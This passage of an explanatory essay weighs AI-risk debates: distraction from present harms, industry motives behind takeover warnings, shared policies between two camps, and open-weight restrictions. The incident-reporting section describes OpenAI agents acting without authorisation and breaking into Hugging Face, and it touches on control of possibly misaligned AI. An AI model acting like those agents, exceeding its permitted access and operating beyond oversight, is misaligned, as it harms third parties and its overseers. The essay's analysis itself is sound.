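Simon and Altay expect these effects to be small compared with the other causes of falling trust, and recent polling fits that view. AP-NORC found that the share of Democrats with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies fell from 72% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. A change of president explains that pattern much better than AI does.

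They also concede that the alarm may have done some good by making people more vigilant, and that overreacting to AI may do less harm on average than underreacting. This weakens their case considerably. A missed threat could do much more harm than a needless warning about deepfakes, which wastes some time and trust. Not every overreaction is justified, however, because a law that restricts speech can last long after the fear behind it has faded.

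### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics make a similar complaint about warnings of an AI takeover. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argue that attention is finite and that legislatures pass a limited number of laws a year.

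Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

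Reading about existential threats from AI made people think it more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This reading did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones.

The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the first experiment, headlines about existential threats slightly raised people's view of AI's capacity for immediate harm. In the second, people who had read such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too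 small to distinguish from zero.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because even if people rate two dangers nine out of ten each, a minister still has to divide limited time and money between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich, more cautiously, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

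Extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) likewise found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that want the public to take AI risks seriously, so they had reason to prefer messages that work. If extinction moves the public so little, it is unlikely to crowd out much public concern about other things, but lawmakers may respond differently.

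### Who gains from takeover warnings

Some people who hold the present-harms view think the distraction is deliberate, or at least convenient. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that while tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, AI executives draw attention to enormous future dangers. He says this makes present dangers look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

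His evidence is mainly a sequence of events. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated an industry-backed warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules. Some months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

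The sequence fits Kayser-Bril's explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that ChatGPT gave politicians a new reason to think about advanced AI. The official documents he cites as free of takeover fears date from 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. He also doubts that executives planned the strategy together. Talk of a takeover didn't stop European legislators from banning nudification apps in 2026, though they might have done more without it.

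The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) makes a stronger argument because it does not depend on anyone's motives. According to the paper, warnings that AI could become all-powerful also advertise it and encourage the idea that America must build such AI before China does. The institute thinks this has reduced the policy debate to whether development should go faster or slower, leaving out the nurses, teachers and other workers who know where AI is causing trouble now.

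Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) is more sympathetic to the companies. Their staff work with unreleased models and sincerely expect both great benefits and great danger, but anyone who warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development will sound like a hypocrite or a salesman.

If a company stands to gain from a warning, that is a good reason to check it, but the warning may still be true. The speaker's proposals can help with that check. Voluntary rules cost a company little, whereas Christiano's demand that companies stop improving their algorithms until they can secure them would cost a great deal. Fears about misinformation deserve the same suspicion. Simon and Altay point out that technology companies can also profit from claims that their products are powerful enough to sway elections, because advertisers want to buy that power.

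### Policies that help either way

Governments can act without first deciding who is right about takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turned out to be wrong. They and three members of the *AI 2027* team looked for such policies in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from 12 November 2025. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find so few.

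The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal if somebody built and deployed such a system within the next decade. Their policies for the meantime include:

- Companies should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
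- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Governments should employ enough experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.

Incident reporting, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, can serve both purposes. One team at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised activity by the company's agents about seven weeks before the company learned that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report what that team saw, outsiders might have pressed it to fix the problem sooner. Hugging Face would have benefited from the warning even if it had no interest in theories of AI takeover, and safety researchers would have learned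 how the agents behaved.

Stronger defences also help against more than one threat. A hospital that secures its network is harder for both criminals and misaligned AI agents to break into. Checks on who buys dangerous biological materials work whether the buyer learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook.

These policies still cost money, and the two sides disagree about what they can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls outside the model can manage the effects of AI even if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* team expects such controls to fail as systems become far more capable than people, so it considers solving alignment essential. The team might also accept handing important decisions to AI if developers could rigorously show that the system was safe.

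Events have already departed from some of what the two sides agreed on. In their Asterisk statement, both sides expected that AI before strong AGI could not work autonomously for long periods, but OpenAI's agents carried on for days. They also said that a rapid, secret improvement in AI's abilities would be dangerous, and that information about the latest trends should reach the public quickly. A year later, Anthropic gave METR internal data on its rate of progress but kept most of the key evidence from the public. Such outside review is a real improvement on secrecy, but it falls well short of the quick public disclosure both sides had called for.

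### The conflict over open-weight models

Some policies help against one danger and make the other worse. Restrictions on open-weight models are the clearest example. If a future model might escape human control, having a few companies hold it under close supervision is safer than letting anyone download and modify it. If the main danger is that companies and governments will abuse AI, the same restrictions increase that danger by leaving control of the technology to a few of them.

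In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly oppose restriction. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a ban would require ever more intrusive enforcement. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one weakness could affect them all, as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Under restriction, only the companies' own researchers could study the models closely. Richards and colleagues add that limits on open release, designed for a runaway AI, could obstruct efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies.

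Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to build AI limits freedom, while spending public money on better defences does not. The principle is less helpful when the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A hospital's patients, for example, have no say in whether a company publishes a model that can be used to attack the hospital.

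They recognise that the other side's fears could prove correct, and recommend that governments promote open models cautiously and prepare to change course. On cyberattacks, they oppose restriction unless the balance between attackers and defenders changes. Rescorla's 2026 judgement suggests that this balance has changed, at least for now.

The strongest case for restriction is for a short delay that gives defenders a head start against cyberattacks. Unlike a release, a delay can be reversed if it proves unnecessary. But a delay also gives the leading companies more time to entrench themselves, and it achieves little if developers elsewhere release an equally capable model in the meantime.
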